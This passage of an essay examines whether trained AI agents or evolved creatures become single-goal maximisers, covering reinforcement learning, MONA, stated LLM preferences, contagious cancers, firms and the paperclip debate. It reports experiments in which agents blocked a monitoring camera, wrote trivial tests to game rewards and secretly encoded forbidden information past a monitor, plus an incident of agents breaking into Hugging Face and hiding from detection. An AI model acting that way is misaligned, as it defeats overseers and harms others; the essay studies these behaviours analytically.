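At first θ is zero, so p is 50 per cent. Each time the machine bends a wire, it gets a reward of 1, and a simple version of a common training rule adds 1 − p to θ. After the first clip, θ is 0.5 and p is 62 per cent. After the second, p is 71 per cent. The machine makes more and more clips because training has made it more likely to bend a wire, but nothing in it represents clips, and it doesn't want them or the reward.

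Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, made the general point that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this computation may have nothing to do with reward. A more complex system might learn to make plans and judge them by a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues called this learned optimisation in 2019, and pointed out that the learned goal can differ from the one the developers used in training. If a machine makes clips all day, its goal might be to make clips, get high scores, win its supervisor's approval or see a full box, and any of these goals could produce the same training record.

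Researchers can sometimes tell such goals apart by changing the situation. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents could still play the game well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The experiment rules out the intended goal, collecting the coin, as an explanation of their behaviour. It doesn't show that they had a different final goal, since a habit of running to the right would produce the same result.

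In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that current AI systems have goals in the full sense. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, whereas a program's "goal" is a narrow target that applies only in a particular context. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. A reader replied that this was true of chatbots, but that newer agents pursue goals for about an hour and the length of the tasks they can manage keeps doubling. The reply shows that agents can hold on to a goal for longer, but an agent that works on an assigned task for a week may still want nothing once it has finished.

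Boudry also argues that a language model's deceptive answers only look like deception, because the model gains nothing by deceiving anyone and its future copies don't depend on whether the lie succeeds. But if a misleading answer gets a higher reward during training, the training rule makes similar answers more likely, although the model has no interest in surviving. Deceptive behaviour can therefore be more than an imitation of deceptive humans in the training text, even if there is no selfish goal behind it.

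### Simulations that evolve the reward

If selection can give an agent an internal reward, the reward need not be a copy of fitness. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated how such rewards evolve. Their creatures lived in a world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions, and the creature adjusted it to reach situations that the first network rated more highly. The researchers set no target for the creatures, which reproduced if they gathered enough energy.

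Populations that both learned and evolved did better than those that did only one. Ackley and Littman also noticed that good inherited habits could shield a bad judgement from selection. For example, a creature born with a strong habit of avoiding carnivores may survive even if its first network rates being near them as good. Selection then does little to correct the mistake, so good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent wants the right things.

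Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg asked in 2010 which internal reward would be best for fitness. They had a simulated agent learn from each of a large set of possible rewards during its lifetime, and measured its fitness. In one experiment, the agent lived in a room with two boxes, and its fitness depended only on how often it ate. In one version, no food appeared in the boxes until halfway through the agent's life. Until then, an agent rewarded only for eating received no reward to learn from. The best reward also encouraged opening boxes, so the agent already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

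In another of their experiments, the agent could eat a worm or use it as bait to catch a fish, which was worth much more. Fishing took a long time to learn. The best reward favoured fish for agents with long lives and worms for agents with short lives, because the short-lived agents would have died before they learned to fish.

The best reward for a limited agent therefore differed from fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in a related paper that an agent with unlimited ability to plan would do best with fitness itself as its reward. A different reward helps only by making up for a limitation, such as too little time to learn or too short a planning horizon. Robson and Robalino's account of inherited tastes has a similar logic.

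If a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible is still learning, its makers may get more paperclips by also rewarding it for exploring, keeping its tools in order and avoiding damage. Selecting machines only for paperclip production could therefore favour one with several internal rewards. But these simulations compare rewards that researchers or evolution supplied, so they don't show which goals a large neural network forms when it learns from a reward.

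### When a shorter horizon helps

The best planning horizon also depends on how much an agent knows. In the 2015 paper *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis studied agents that planned with a model of the world estimated from limited data. Even when the researchers judged the results with a high discount factor, the agents often did better by planning with a lower one.

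A short planning horizon can work better than a long one for much the same reason that a simple curve can predict better than a complicated one. With a long horizon, more plans can look best, so one is more likely to look good only because of errors in the data. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each step correctly, it has a 77 per cent chance of predicting all of a five-step plan correctly, but only an 8 per cent chance for a 50-step plan.

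A short horizon also has a drawback. An agent that receives one clip per step for ever values the whole stream at 1/(1 − d) clips, where d is its discount factor. That is 100 clips if d is 0.99 but 10 if d is 0.9, so the agent with the lower discount factor may ignore 90 clips' worth of future results. Jiang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the total loss that includes both effects. The error from bad data shrinks as the agent collects more data, so the best discount factor for planning rises towards the one used to judge the agent.

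In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ron Amit, Ron Meir and Kamil Ciosek showed that, for some learning methods, lowering the discount factor has the same effect as adding a penalty on large estimates of future value. How much this helps depends on the amount of data and how it is distributed, so a lower discount factor isn't always better.

Selection acting on ignorant agents could favour short-sighted planning even when only long-term results counted. As with the weak chess program, such planning wouldn't be a pure time preference. The discount factor developers choose for training doesn't show that an agent has one either, since they may have chosen it to make learning more stable.

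### Training that looks one step ahead

Shortening the horizon can also keep an agent from learning plans the developers don't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a way of doing this called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA counts only the reward for the action itself, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. The agent can still learn useful long plans, because an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The overseer judges this without seeing how the action turns out.

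One of the three MONA experiments takes place in a small simulated world, where an agent earns a reward for putting a box in the right place. The designers want it to deliver only one box and monitor it with a camera, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera and then delivering two. If cheating doubles the reward but delays it by three steps, it yields more discounted reward under ordinary training when 2 × d³ is greater than 1, where d is the discount factor per step. This requires d to be above about 0.79. With MONA, blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use in it won't reward it either.

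The other experiments used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model in two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method ten times from different random starting points.

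In the third task, a model reviewed loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected whether the loan would be repaid. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's notes. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality secretly in its notes and use it when making the decision. This bears on Boudry's argument about deception because the reward produced actual deceptive behaviour, though in a task the researchers had designed to reward evasion. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model hid the information to protect itself.

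Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA's training objective gives an agent no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, so one-step tricks remain possible, such as misleading the overseer about what an action will do. The paper's experiments show that multi-step tricks can return if the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes.

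A short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could carry out a multi-step trick for reasons other than its reward, such as a character its developers gave it. MONA removes one source of harmful long-term plans but doesn't determine the agent's goals, so it differs from giving a paperclip maximiser a high discount rate. MONA may also prevent the agent from discovering good plans that its overseers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, because they can do only limited harm.

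### What language models say they prefer

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers and look for a pattern in its answers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

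They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because the models didn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that a model will choose the one with the higher average 84 per cent of the time.

The larger models were more consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model settled each pair by a coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. Larger models also expressed more decisive preferences across the range of outcomes.

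Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems that become more coherent with scale. A coherent value system can include many goals, unlike a paperclip maximiser's, because a utility function can combine any number of concerns. A person with consistent tastes in food, music and politics could have one. An agent that valued only paperclips would be indifferent between most pairs of outcomes, unless one of them helped it to make clips. Larger models' clear preferences about so many different things are therefore some evidence against a single narrow goal.

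This evidence comes from what the models say, though, and a capable paperclip maximiser could give whatever answers its makers expected. A model might also learn from human writing which answers are common without acting on them. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" makes a slight preference harder to distinguish from a tendency to pick something when pressed. To find out whether the stated preferences are goals, researchers would have to test whether the model gives up something to satisfy them when it can act.

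Mazeika and colleagues also offered models different amounts of money after different delays. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, one of the larger models. An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), had fitted such a curve to language models' choices about sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models in that study discounted more steeply than humans.

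These curves don't measure how much a model cares about the future. Money can earn interest, so even a perfectly patient investor prefers to have it sooner, and a language model has no obvious use for money. The model may be reporting what a person would choose, and psychologists have published many human choices of this kind. As with people, answers from a single session also can't show whether a model would later reverse its plans.

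### Drifting towards one quantity

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested what language models do when they have to balance several aims over many steps. The simplest task in their BioBlue project was to keep a single quantity close to a target, as an animal keeps its temperature steady. Another was to keep two quantities near their targets. In a third kind of task, the model collected two goods, and each extra unit of the same good was worth less than the last, so the sensible strategy was to collect some of both.

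The models often did this well at first, which suggests that they understood the instructions. But in some runs they later began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the other, and they usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues compare this to a runaway optimiser and suggest that language models may have an underlying bias towards pursuing a single objective without limit.

The behaviour resembles a paperclip maximiser's, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model is repeating a pattern in its own earlier actions. It can see those actions at every step, and language models are good at continuing patterns, so if it happens to increase the same quantity several times in a row, it may keep doing so. A paperclip maximiser would continue in order to make more clips, and would look for another way to make them if somebody blocked the first. Researchers could distinguish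 the two by removing the record of earlier actions or by changing which action increases the quantity. A model that was only repeating itself would probably return to balancing its aims in the first test and keep taking the old action in the second.

In July 2026, while pursuing a narrow task in a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of Boudry's readers cited this as evidence that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI no longer held, because the agents stole credentials and spread their activity over many temporary systems to avoid detection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked.

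If METR is right, the agents were evading detection as a means to something else, and survival or copying need not have been a goal in itself. Their interest in the scoring program could reflect a desire for high scores or an attempt to complete the assigned test by any available method. An agent that wanted scores for their own sake should keep trying to influence the scoring program after its task ended, while one that only wanted to complete the test should stop.

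## What organisms, firms and past populations show

Experiments on AI systems last for weeks at most, whereas natural selection has acted on organisms for more than three billion years. Biologists know of no animal that pursues a single final goal. Most animals presumably don't know that mating leads to offspring, so they can't want to reproduce. They want food, warmth, safety and sex instead.

### Why animals have many drives

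Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that an animal carries out adaptations, the habits and tastes that helped its ancestors to reproduce, instead of working out which action would leave the most descendants. Natural selection can make a tendency more common only if it has helped animals to reproduce on average over many generations, so it cannot fit one animal's behaviour to one particular situation.

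Robson and Robalino explained that an animal with inherited tastes does not have to track how many offspring its choices produce. Each drive responds to something the animal can sense, such as an empty stomach, and weakens once the animal has had enough, so a thirsty animal that has eaten enough stops eating and looks for water.

Tooby and Cosmides went further and said that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. In *Adaptation executers not fitness maximizers*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter called this confused, because the chess computer Deep Blue also just executes instructions, and that is how it finds the moves with the best expected results. He thought organisms maximise their expected fitness in the same way, although their expectations may be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. Another replied that Deep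 Blue calculates a value for each position, whereas animals think about food and mates and never about fitness. The claim of impossibility does seem too strong, because a program could store the goal and estimate the results of its actions, however badly. But the comparison with Deep Blue doesn't show that any animal works like that.

People who use contraception are a good test, because they know that sex can lead to children and choose to prevent it. The first commenter answered that contraception needn't reduce fitness, since parents with fewer children can give each of them more. This might explain why some people have only two children, but not why others choose to have none. Another participant said that a theory able to explain them could explain anything. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would also do things that hardly anyone does. A man, for example, would donate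 sperm at every clinic that would take him, since he could have dozens of children with almost no effort or expense.

Selection may still be responding to contraception. If 1 per cent of people had a heritable wish for a large family, and it gave them 20 per cent more children than everyone else, their descendants would become the majority after 26 generations, or nearly 800 years. Reliable contraception has been widely available for little more than two generations. Even then, selection would have spread one more drive, the wish for a large family, which people can have without caring about descendants as such.

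The absence of single-goal animals could mean that selection works against single goals, perhaps because an agent with only one neglects other things it needs. It could also mean, as Christiano argued, that selection has hardly ever acted on planners. Both explanations fit what we see in mice and beetles, and they differ only in what they imply about capable planners. Humans are the best planners so far, but they inherited most of their drives from ancestors who planned much less.

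An animal that deliberately maximises its fitness would leave more descendants only if its estimates were good enough to beat its inherited drives and the extra thinking didn't use too much energy. One commenter thought that selection should favour such an animal because it would leave more descendants by definition. Among the newest planners, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face appeared to METR to be trying to pass a test by tricking the scoring program, but this doesn't show that they had any goal that would outlast the test.

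### Tumours that outlive their hosts

Cancer cells are closer to single-objective optimisers than animals are, although they don't plan. Inside a body, selection favours the cells that divide fastest and best escape its controls. But a tumour that kills its host dies too, which ends its advantage over other cells.

A few tumours have escaped this by spreading to new hosts. *Open questions*, an article on how to tell individual animals apart, lists contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. The canine cancer began in a single dog and spreads when living cancer cells pass between dogs during mating. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, a review of contagious cancers, estimates that it is 4,000 to 8,500 years old, though an earlier estimate was about 11,000. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports that it now infects dogs in at least 90 countries.

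The canine tumour usually shrinks after three to nine months and seldom kills. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, the exceptions are puppies and dogs with weak immune systems. The dogs' defences therefore probably do a lot to keep the tumour mild. A dog that survives and keeps mating can pass the tumour on. The Tasmanian devil's tumours usually kill their hosts, but devils spread them by biting one another, often well before the sick animal dies.

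The canine tumour has lasted despite copying itself imperfectly. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and they carry a few genes of their own. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* compared mitochondrial DNA from 449 tumours around the world and found that, at least five times, the tumour had taken mitochondria from a dog it was infecting. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that harmful mutations build up in the tumour's mitochondria, so it can't continue indefinitely without replacements. A paperclip maximiser could similarly replace worn-out machinery by taking it from others, but it couldn't repair a corrupted goal this way, because nobody else would have a copy.

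### When killing the host pays

The myxoma virus shows how the chance of reaching a new host affects how quickly selection favours killing the current one. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control its rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the laboratory rabbits that caught it, usually in less than two weeks. Over the following years, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected strains from the wild and tested them on laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had never been exposed to the virus. Within a few years, the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent of these rabbits and took about two and a half to four weeks.

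Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that takes longer to die has more time to infect others. But rabbits with the mildest strains recovered sooner and had less virus in their sores, so selection favoured strains of intermediate virulence.

Suppose two strains both make a rabbit infectious on day 6. The fast strain causes one new infection a day and kills the rabbit on day 12, after six infections. The slow strain causes one every two days and kills on day 23, after an average of 8.5. Once most rabbits are dead or immune and the number of infected ones is steady, the slow strain wins because it causes more infections in total. But in a new outbreak, when there are plenty of healthy rabbits, the fast strain doubles every 3.4 days and the slow one every 4.1 days. The fast strain grows faster because its infections come sooner, which is also why early breeders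 outgrew late ones.

The balance also shifts as the host evolves. Fenner's group found that one strain killed about 90 per cent of wild rabbits at first, but only about a quarter after seven epidemics, because the survivors had passed on their resistance. Resistant rabbits clear mild strains quickly, so more lethal strains regain the advantage, and later Australian strains were again very lethal to laboratory rabbits.

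A virus has no preferences, but selection has made a slow strain of myxoma act much like an owner with a low discount rate, who lets a stock of animals live because it will yield more later. A fast strain in a new outbreak resembles an owner who can always find another stock. The virus and the canine tumour both turn their hosts into copies of themselves, so they are replicators in Tyler's sense. Their success doesn't show that something could last if it used the same resources to make objects that didn't help it survive.

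### Firms and the profit test

Firms do make things other than copies of themselves, and economists often treat them as if they pursued one goal, profit. Alchian argued in 1950 that economists can do this even if no manager has that goal. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. If only one road has petrol stations, the travellers on the others soon run out of fuel. Someone who knows which road has the petrol stations can predict where there will still be traffic without knowing what any of the drivers intended.

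The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes a passage in which Alchian says that firms survive by making positive profits, not necessarily the largest possible ones. A firm can afford another goal if it has enough profit to spare. Suppose a firm's profits would be 10 per cent of its sales, but its owner spends 3 per cent of sales on paperclips that he keeps in a warehouse. The firm still makes money, though it has less to invest than a rival that doesn't buy them. If competition then cuts profits before the paperclip spending to 2 per cent of sales, the owner must give up the paperclips or lose money every year.

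The survival of profitable firms is thus weak evidence about firms' goals. It is also weak evidence about their patience, because a firm can be profitable this year whether or not it is investing enough for the next decade.

Economists have long worried that a stock market listing makes managers short-sighted. Suppose a project would lower this year's earnings by $1 million and raise them by $300,000 in every later year. A manager who cares only about total earnings over this year and the next three will reject it, because it loses $100,000 over that period. An owner who expects to keep the firm for ten years, including this one, would gain $1.7 million.

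*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed American firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2011. Each year, the private firms added an average of 6.8 per cent of their total assets to their buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, against 3.7 per cent for the listed firms. The private firms also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities, which the researchers measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private firms raised yearly investment by about 1.2 per cent of their assets and listed firms by about 0.3 per cent.

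This gap could have other causes, such as managers of listed firms avoiding difficult decisions. To check, Asker and colleagues looked at how strongly share prices reacted to news about earnings. Where prices hardly reacted, listed and private firms responded about equally to investment opportunities. The more prices reacted, the less listed firms responded, as one would expect if managers were cutting investment to protect the share price. Firms that listed their shares without raising new money also invested less afterwards.

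However, the largest tenth of listed firms responded more strongly to opportunities than the private firms did, and the data on private firms left out research and development. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used tax returns from a representative sample of all American corporations and found instead that listed and private firms invested about equally in physical capital. Listed firms spent roughly 50 per cent more on research and development relative to their assets, and pressure over earnings reduced this lead without eliminating it.

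Research usually takes longer to pay off than machinery, so Feldman and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that listed firms are short-sighted in general. Listed firms may still choose safer research. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, which covers 1997 to 2008, found that listed firms' patents relied more on existing knowledge and were less exploratory than those of private firms. It gives the stock market's shorter investment horizon as a key reason. Both kinds of study find that earnings pressure affects investment, but their results differ on whether listed firms invest less overall.

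Even if a listing shortens a firm's horizon, listed firms haven't disappeared. Asker and colleagues estimate that the 0.06 per cent of American firms with a listing in 2010 made nearly half of all business investment in buildings and equipment. A listing gives a firm cheaper capital, which may make up for some short-sightedness. Blume and Easley's agents all trade in the same market on the same terms, so none has a similar advantage to offset its impatience.

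### Patience and the fall in interest rates

The history of interest rates is the longest record that bears on patience in human populations. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, cite estimates that the global interest rate, after inflation, fell from 11 or 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent today. The return on land in England fell from around 10 per cent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 per cent. An earlier version of their paper gives rates of 20 to 25 per cent for ancient Sumer and 9 to 12 per cent for Egypt in the first century AD.

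As in the market models, if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the interest rate should equal the growth rate of consumption plus the discount rate. Consumption hardly grew before 1800 and grew faster afterwards, which should have raised interest rates. Interest rates did not rise to match, so if the formula is right, people's discount rates must have fallen. Stefanski and Trew attribute this fall to patient families becoming more common, without assuming that individuals became more patient during their lives.

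Each family line in the model has a fixed discount rate, which children inherit exactly. In each 25-year generation, parents divide their income between their own consumption, raising children and buying land to leave to them. Patient parents spend more on children and land because the benefits of both come later. The sizes of two family lines that start out equal diverge at the same rate as two agents' fortunes in the market models. If one line discounts at 5 per cent a year and the other at 6, the ratio of the patient line's size to the other's rises by 28 per cent each generation. After 700 years, the patient line is about 1,100 times as large.

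Stefanski and Trew took today's spread of discount rates from experiments in Denmark and an international survey, then ran their model backwards to estimate how patient people would have been in 1300. They also ran versions in which everyone has the same discount rate, so that selection can't act. The simplest version of the model has a fixed amount of land and no technical progress. Another adds capital that people can build up and matches the actual growth of population and income. In the last version, people also save more when they expect to live longer.

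| Version of the model | Change in interest rate, 1300–2000, with selection | Change without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed land | fall of 9 points | fall of less than 2 points |
| Growing income and capital | fall of over 6 points | rise of more than 2 points |
| Growing income and capital, with longer lives encouraging saving | fall of 8 points | fall of 0.6 points |

The rate actually fell by nearly 11 percentage points, measured by the average trend. Selection accounts for 59 to 69 per cent of that fall, depending on the version. Comparing only the first and last dates gives 97 to 116 per cent, where a figure above 100 means that selection alone would have lowered the rate by more than it actually fell. Comparing the highest and lowest rates gives 53 to 69 per cent. The abstract of the published version, *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2024), says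 that selection "alone is the key" to the decline. The 2023 figures better fit the 2023 version's more modest claim that selection can explain most of it.

Two rival explanations don't fit the timing. Life expectancy was flat until the nineteenth century, so it can't explain the earlier fall in interest rates. People may become more patient as they grow richer, as Mell and colleagues propose, but average incomes rose little before the industrial revolution. Lenders may also have charged less because borrowers became less likely to default. Stefanski and Trew accept that this is plausible for the ancient civilisations, but think it less likely for the period since 1300, because the global figures follow the leading financial power of each period, such as Genoa in the fourteenth century and Britain in the eighteenth. Even so, lending to fourteenth-century Genoa may have been riskier than lending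 to a modern state.

The economic historian Gregory Clark offers a closer rival explanation, which he calls the survival of the richest. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer men left more surviving children. In Clark's account, wealth itself kept the children alive, and patience spread along with other habits that made families rich. Stefanski and Trew reply that patience came first, because patient people save more and so become wealthy. Their model reproduces the pattern in the wills quite closely for bequests of up to five times the median. But both accounts predict that richer men will have more surviving children, so the wills can't show which is right.

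The weakest part of the evidence is the link between patience and family size. In German survey data, people who rated themselves as more patient had more children, even after the researchers allowed for age, income and other differences. Studies in Bangladesh and Indian villages found similar results. But a self-rating on a scale from 0 to 10 can't confirm that one percentage point of discounting makes a family line grow 28 per cent larger in a generation. Nobody measured patience in 1300, so the figures for the starting population's patience come from the model.

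Stefanski and Trew find that random differences in patience between parents and children would speed up the change, because children who happen to be more patient than their parents have more descendants. Imperfect inheritance would slow the change only if children's patience tended strongly back towards the average.

Selection spreads patience in this model because patient parents use some of their resources to raise more children. An equally patient family that saved everything for a vast stock of paperclips might become very rich, but its patience would not spread through the population.

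## What the paperclip maximiser proves in arguments about shared values

Biologists know of no animal that behaves like a paperclip maximiser, but this counts against only some of the arguments that use the example. People use it as a proof, a prediction or a metaphor. As a proof, it only has to be a possible case of an agent that is intelligent without valuing what humans value. People who use it as a prediction think AI developers are likely to build something similar, so they need evidence about how developers make and choose machines. As a metaphor, it stands for any powerful agent that is indifferent to humans, however many goals it has.

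Yudkowsky takes the paperclip maximiser to show that human values are contingent, meaning that an intelligent agent could have quite different ones. He also takes it to show how a machine could destroy humanity even if its makers were competent and meant no harm. Human values are contingent if such a machine is possible, but humanity is in danger only if somebody builds one and it becomes very powerful.

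### Arguing at cross purposes

In one forum discussion about whether agents could agree on ethics, a participant called the paperclip maximiser a straw man. He said it couldn't compete with other agents, so it could arise only if a singleton went wrong. Another participant replied that everyone who talks about paperclip maximisers is talking about singletons that have gone wrong.

These statements are compatible. The critic accepted that the machine was a fair example of a danger, but objected that people also used it to dismiss the hope of agreement on values, although one badly designed machine would have little influence among many agents. His opponents kept arguing that the machine was dangerous. One insisted that it would compete perfectly well, since it would kill everybody first and make paperclips afterwards. The critic answered that it would eventually discount the future, or doubt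 that it could keep the universe, and would then start making clips and stop competing. Somebody else pointed out that if it had already taken over the solar system, its defeat a thousand years later would not help humans.

They also had different groups in mind when they spoke of agreement. The critic thought his opponents were using one imagined machine that cared only about paperclips to argue that no values could be widely shared. One of them replied that people who discuss agreement on values usually mean agreement among humans, or perhaps among all conscious life from Earth. He thought it obvious, and not very interesting, that no value is shared by every possible mind. Another suggested counting the minds that could arise naturally and giving more weight to the more likely ones, in which case a paperclip maximiser might hardly count.

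Tyler complained that the metaphor had no clear boundary. One person told him a superintelligent cockroach would count as a paperclip maximiser, but another used the term only for a literal maker of paperclips. Tyler then asked how close an agent must come to what humans want before it stops being a paperclip maximiser. He thought the category reflected human interests rather than a natural division among machines. His opponents agreed, and said humans have good reason to sort superintelligences by whether they do what humans want.

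This justifies having the category but doesn't establish where it ends. Tyler suggested a scale of desirability instead. One opponent answered that most simple designs for a superintelligence would kill everyone, so even a failed utopia would be quite an achievement. But that is a prediction about designs, and the metaphor isn't evidence for it.

Some people have extended the metaphor to humans. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that utilitarians "have paperclipper problems, too". A powerful utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible might decide that human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms. Carlsmith hopes that powerful humans wouldn't behave like this. But if the metaphor covers utilitarians, it no longer describes only values that are alien to humans.

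### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips effectively, because making them is an achievable goal. The strong form, which Taylor rejects, adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself.

A chess program shows why the strong form is attractive. The program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program searches just as skilfully for ways to lose. Its goal is separate from its skill, so either can be changed without affecting the other. Taylor objects that goals and skill may not be so easy to separate in a general intelligence.

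The weak form is hard to deny, and it refutes the claim that every intelligent agent must care about humans, but not the claim that nearly all of them would. Similarly, the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd, although all the rest are.

Even the strong form doesn't show that good machines are hard to build. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* points out that if the right goal took scarcely more work to specify than the goal of making diamonds, building a nice machine might be fairly easy. Showing that it is hard also requires showing that human values take a lot of work to specify. One critic doubted that a machine would need all of them, because the moral part might be simpler than the whole, and philosophers have long looked for simple principles behind it. He added that some of the non-moral things humans value make them dangerous to one another.

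Another forum user thought that human values might be easier to specify than paperclips. A machine could look back at the process that created it and find humans there, whereas paperclips depend on human history and many accidents of culture. Somebody replied that "paperclips" means any object a machine might fill the universe with. Making a machine pursue one particular object is hard, and much harder than making one that pursues some object or other. This reply is reasonable if the example is a prediction about accidents, as it is in Yudkowsky's later account.

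### The pebble sorters

In a parable by Yudkowsky, a species cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The pebble sorters can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they accept heaps of 7 and 13 and reject heaps of 8. They once fought a war over whether a heap of 1,957 was correct, and decided it wasn't when they saw a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. Correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles, and 1,957 is 103 times 19, but the sorters haven't noticed this. Some of them expect that a very intelligent machine would build correct heaps, because smarter sorters have always built better ones.

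Several readers pointed out that a superintelligence would easily see that the sorters were talking about prime numbers. But understanding the rule wouldn't give it a reason to build heaps. One reader asked another, who could tell that a heap of 8 was incorrect, whether he would now dedicate his life to sorting pebbles.

Yudkowsky also claims that no argument moves every possible mind. An argument affects a mind only through that mind's own workings, so for any mind that changes its behaviour in response, one can imagine another that doesn't. Defenders of shared values reply that one can equally imagine a mind that denies that 103 times 19 is 1,957, and nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. They say the interesting question is what rational agents would accept.

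The problem with the comparison is that bad arithmetic harms any agent that has to plan. A paperclip maximiser that multiplies wrongly will run out of steel, but it can ignore a moral argument without failing at anything it wants. If rationality means being good at achieving one's goals, it gives every agent a reason to get its sums right, but not a reason to care about humans or heaps.

One participant thought that rational pebble sorters would give up sorting if they could find no reason for it, just as people sometimes collect stamps for years and then decide it is pointless. Another replied that sorting seems reasonable to the sorters without any justification. The stamp collector is also a poor model for a single-goal agent because he has other goals. He can decide that stamps matter less to him than friends or travel, but an agent that values only paperclips has nothing to compare them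 with.

### Ways in which values might converge

The participant who mentioned stamps also argued that most rational agents would be messily designed or evolved, so they could revise their goals and perhaps reach a common ethics through their shared rationality. As evidence that goals change, he said that people want different things at 5, 20 and 60. His opponent thought children and adults might have roughly the same underlying goals but pursue them in different ways. Someone else objected that the first participant was generalising about rational agents from a single species.

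Being able to revise goals doesn't determine which goals an agent will end up with. Suppose two machines each want both paperclips and staples, but one cares slightly more about paperclips and the other about staples. If the two goals conflict, each machine may drop the weaker one to end the conflict. Both would have revised their goals for the same reason, but they would have less in common than before.

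Having evolved might do more than being rational to give agents shared values. Yudkowsky thought an evolved alien species was highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, because natural selection produces learning from rewards more easily than planning. He thought humanlike boredom had a medium chance and a sense of humour a low one. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or a programmer's mistake, he gave pleasure and pain a medium chance and the other two a low one. These are guesses, and one reader complained that he gave hardly any arguments for them. But they suggest that the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to how much evolved creatures have in common.

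The forum user Perplexed, who wanted to govern machines by trade, was interested in theories of ethics in which agents' values converge. Bargaining is one way for agents with different goals to reach common rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply formal game theory to an ethical problem. In a 1954 lecture, he used a bargaining problem devised by the mathematician John Nash to argue for a particular way of dividing things fairly.

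Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have to divide 100 tonnes of steel. If they fight over it, the paperclip maximiser expects to end up with 10 tonnes and the staple maximiser with 30, and they destroy the rest. Nash's solution is the division that gives the largest product of their gains compared with fighting:

(x − 10) × (100 − x − 30)

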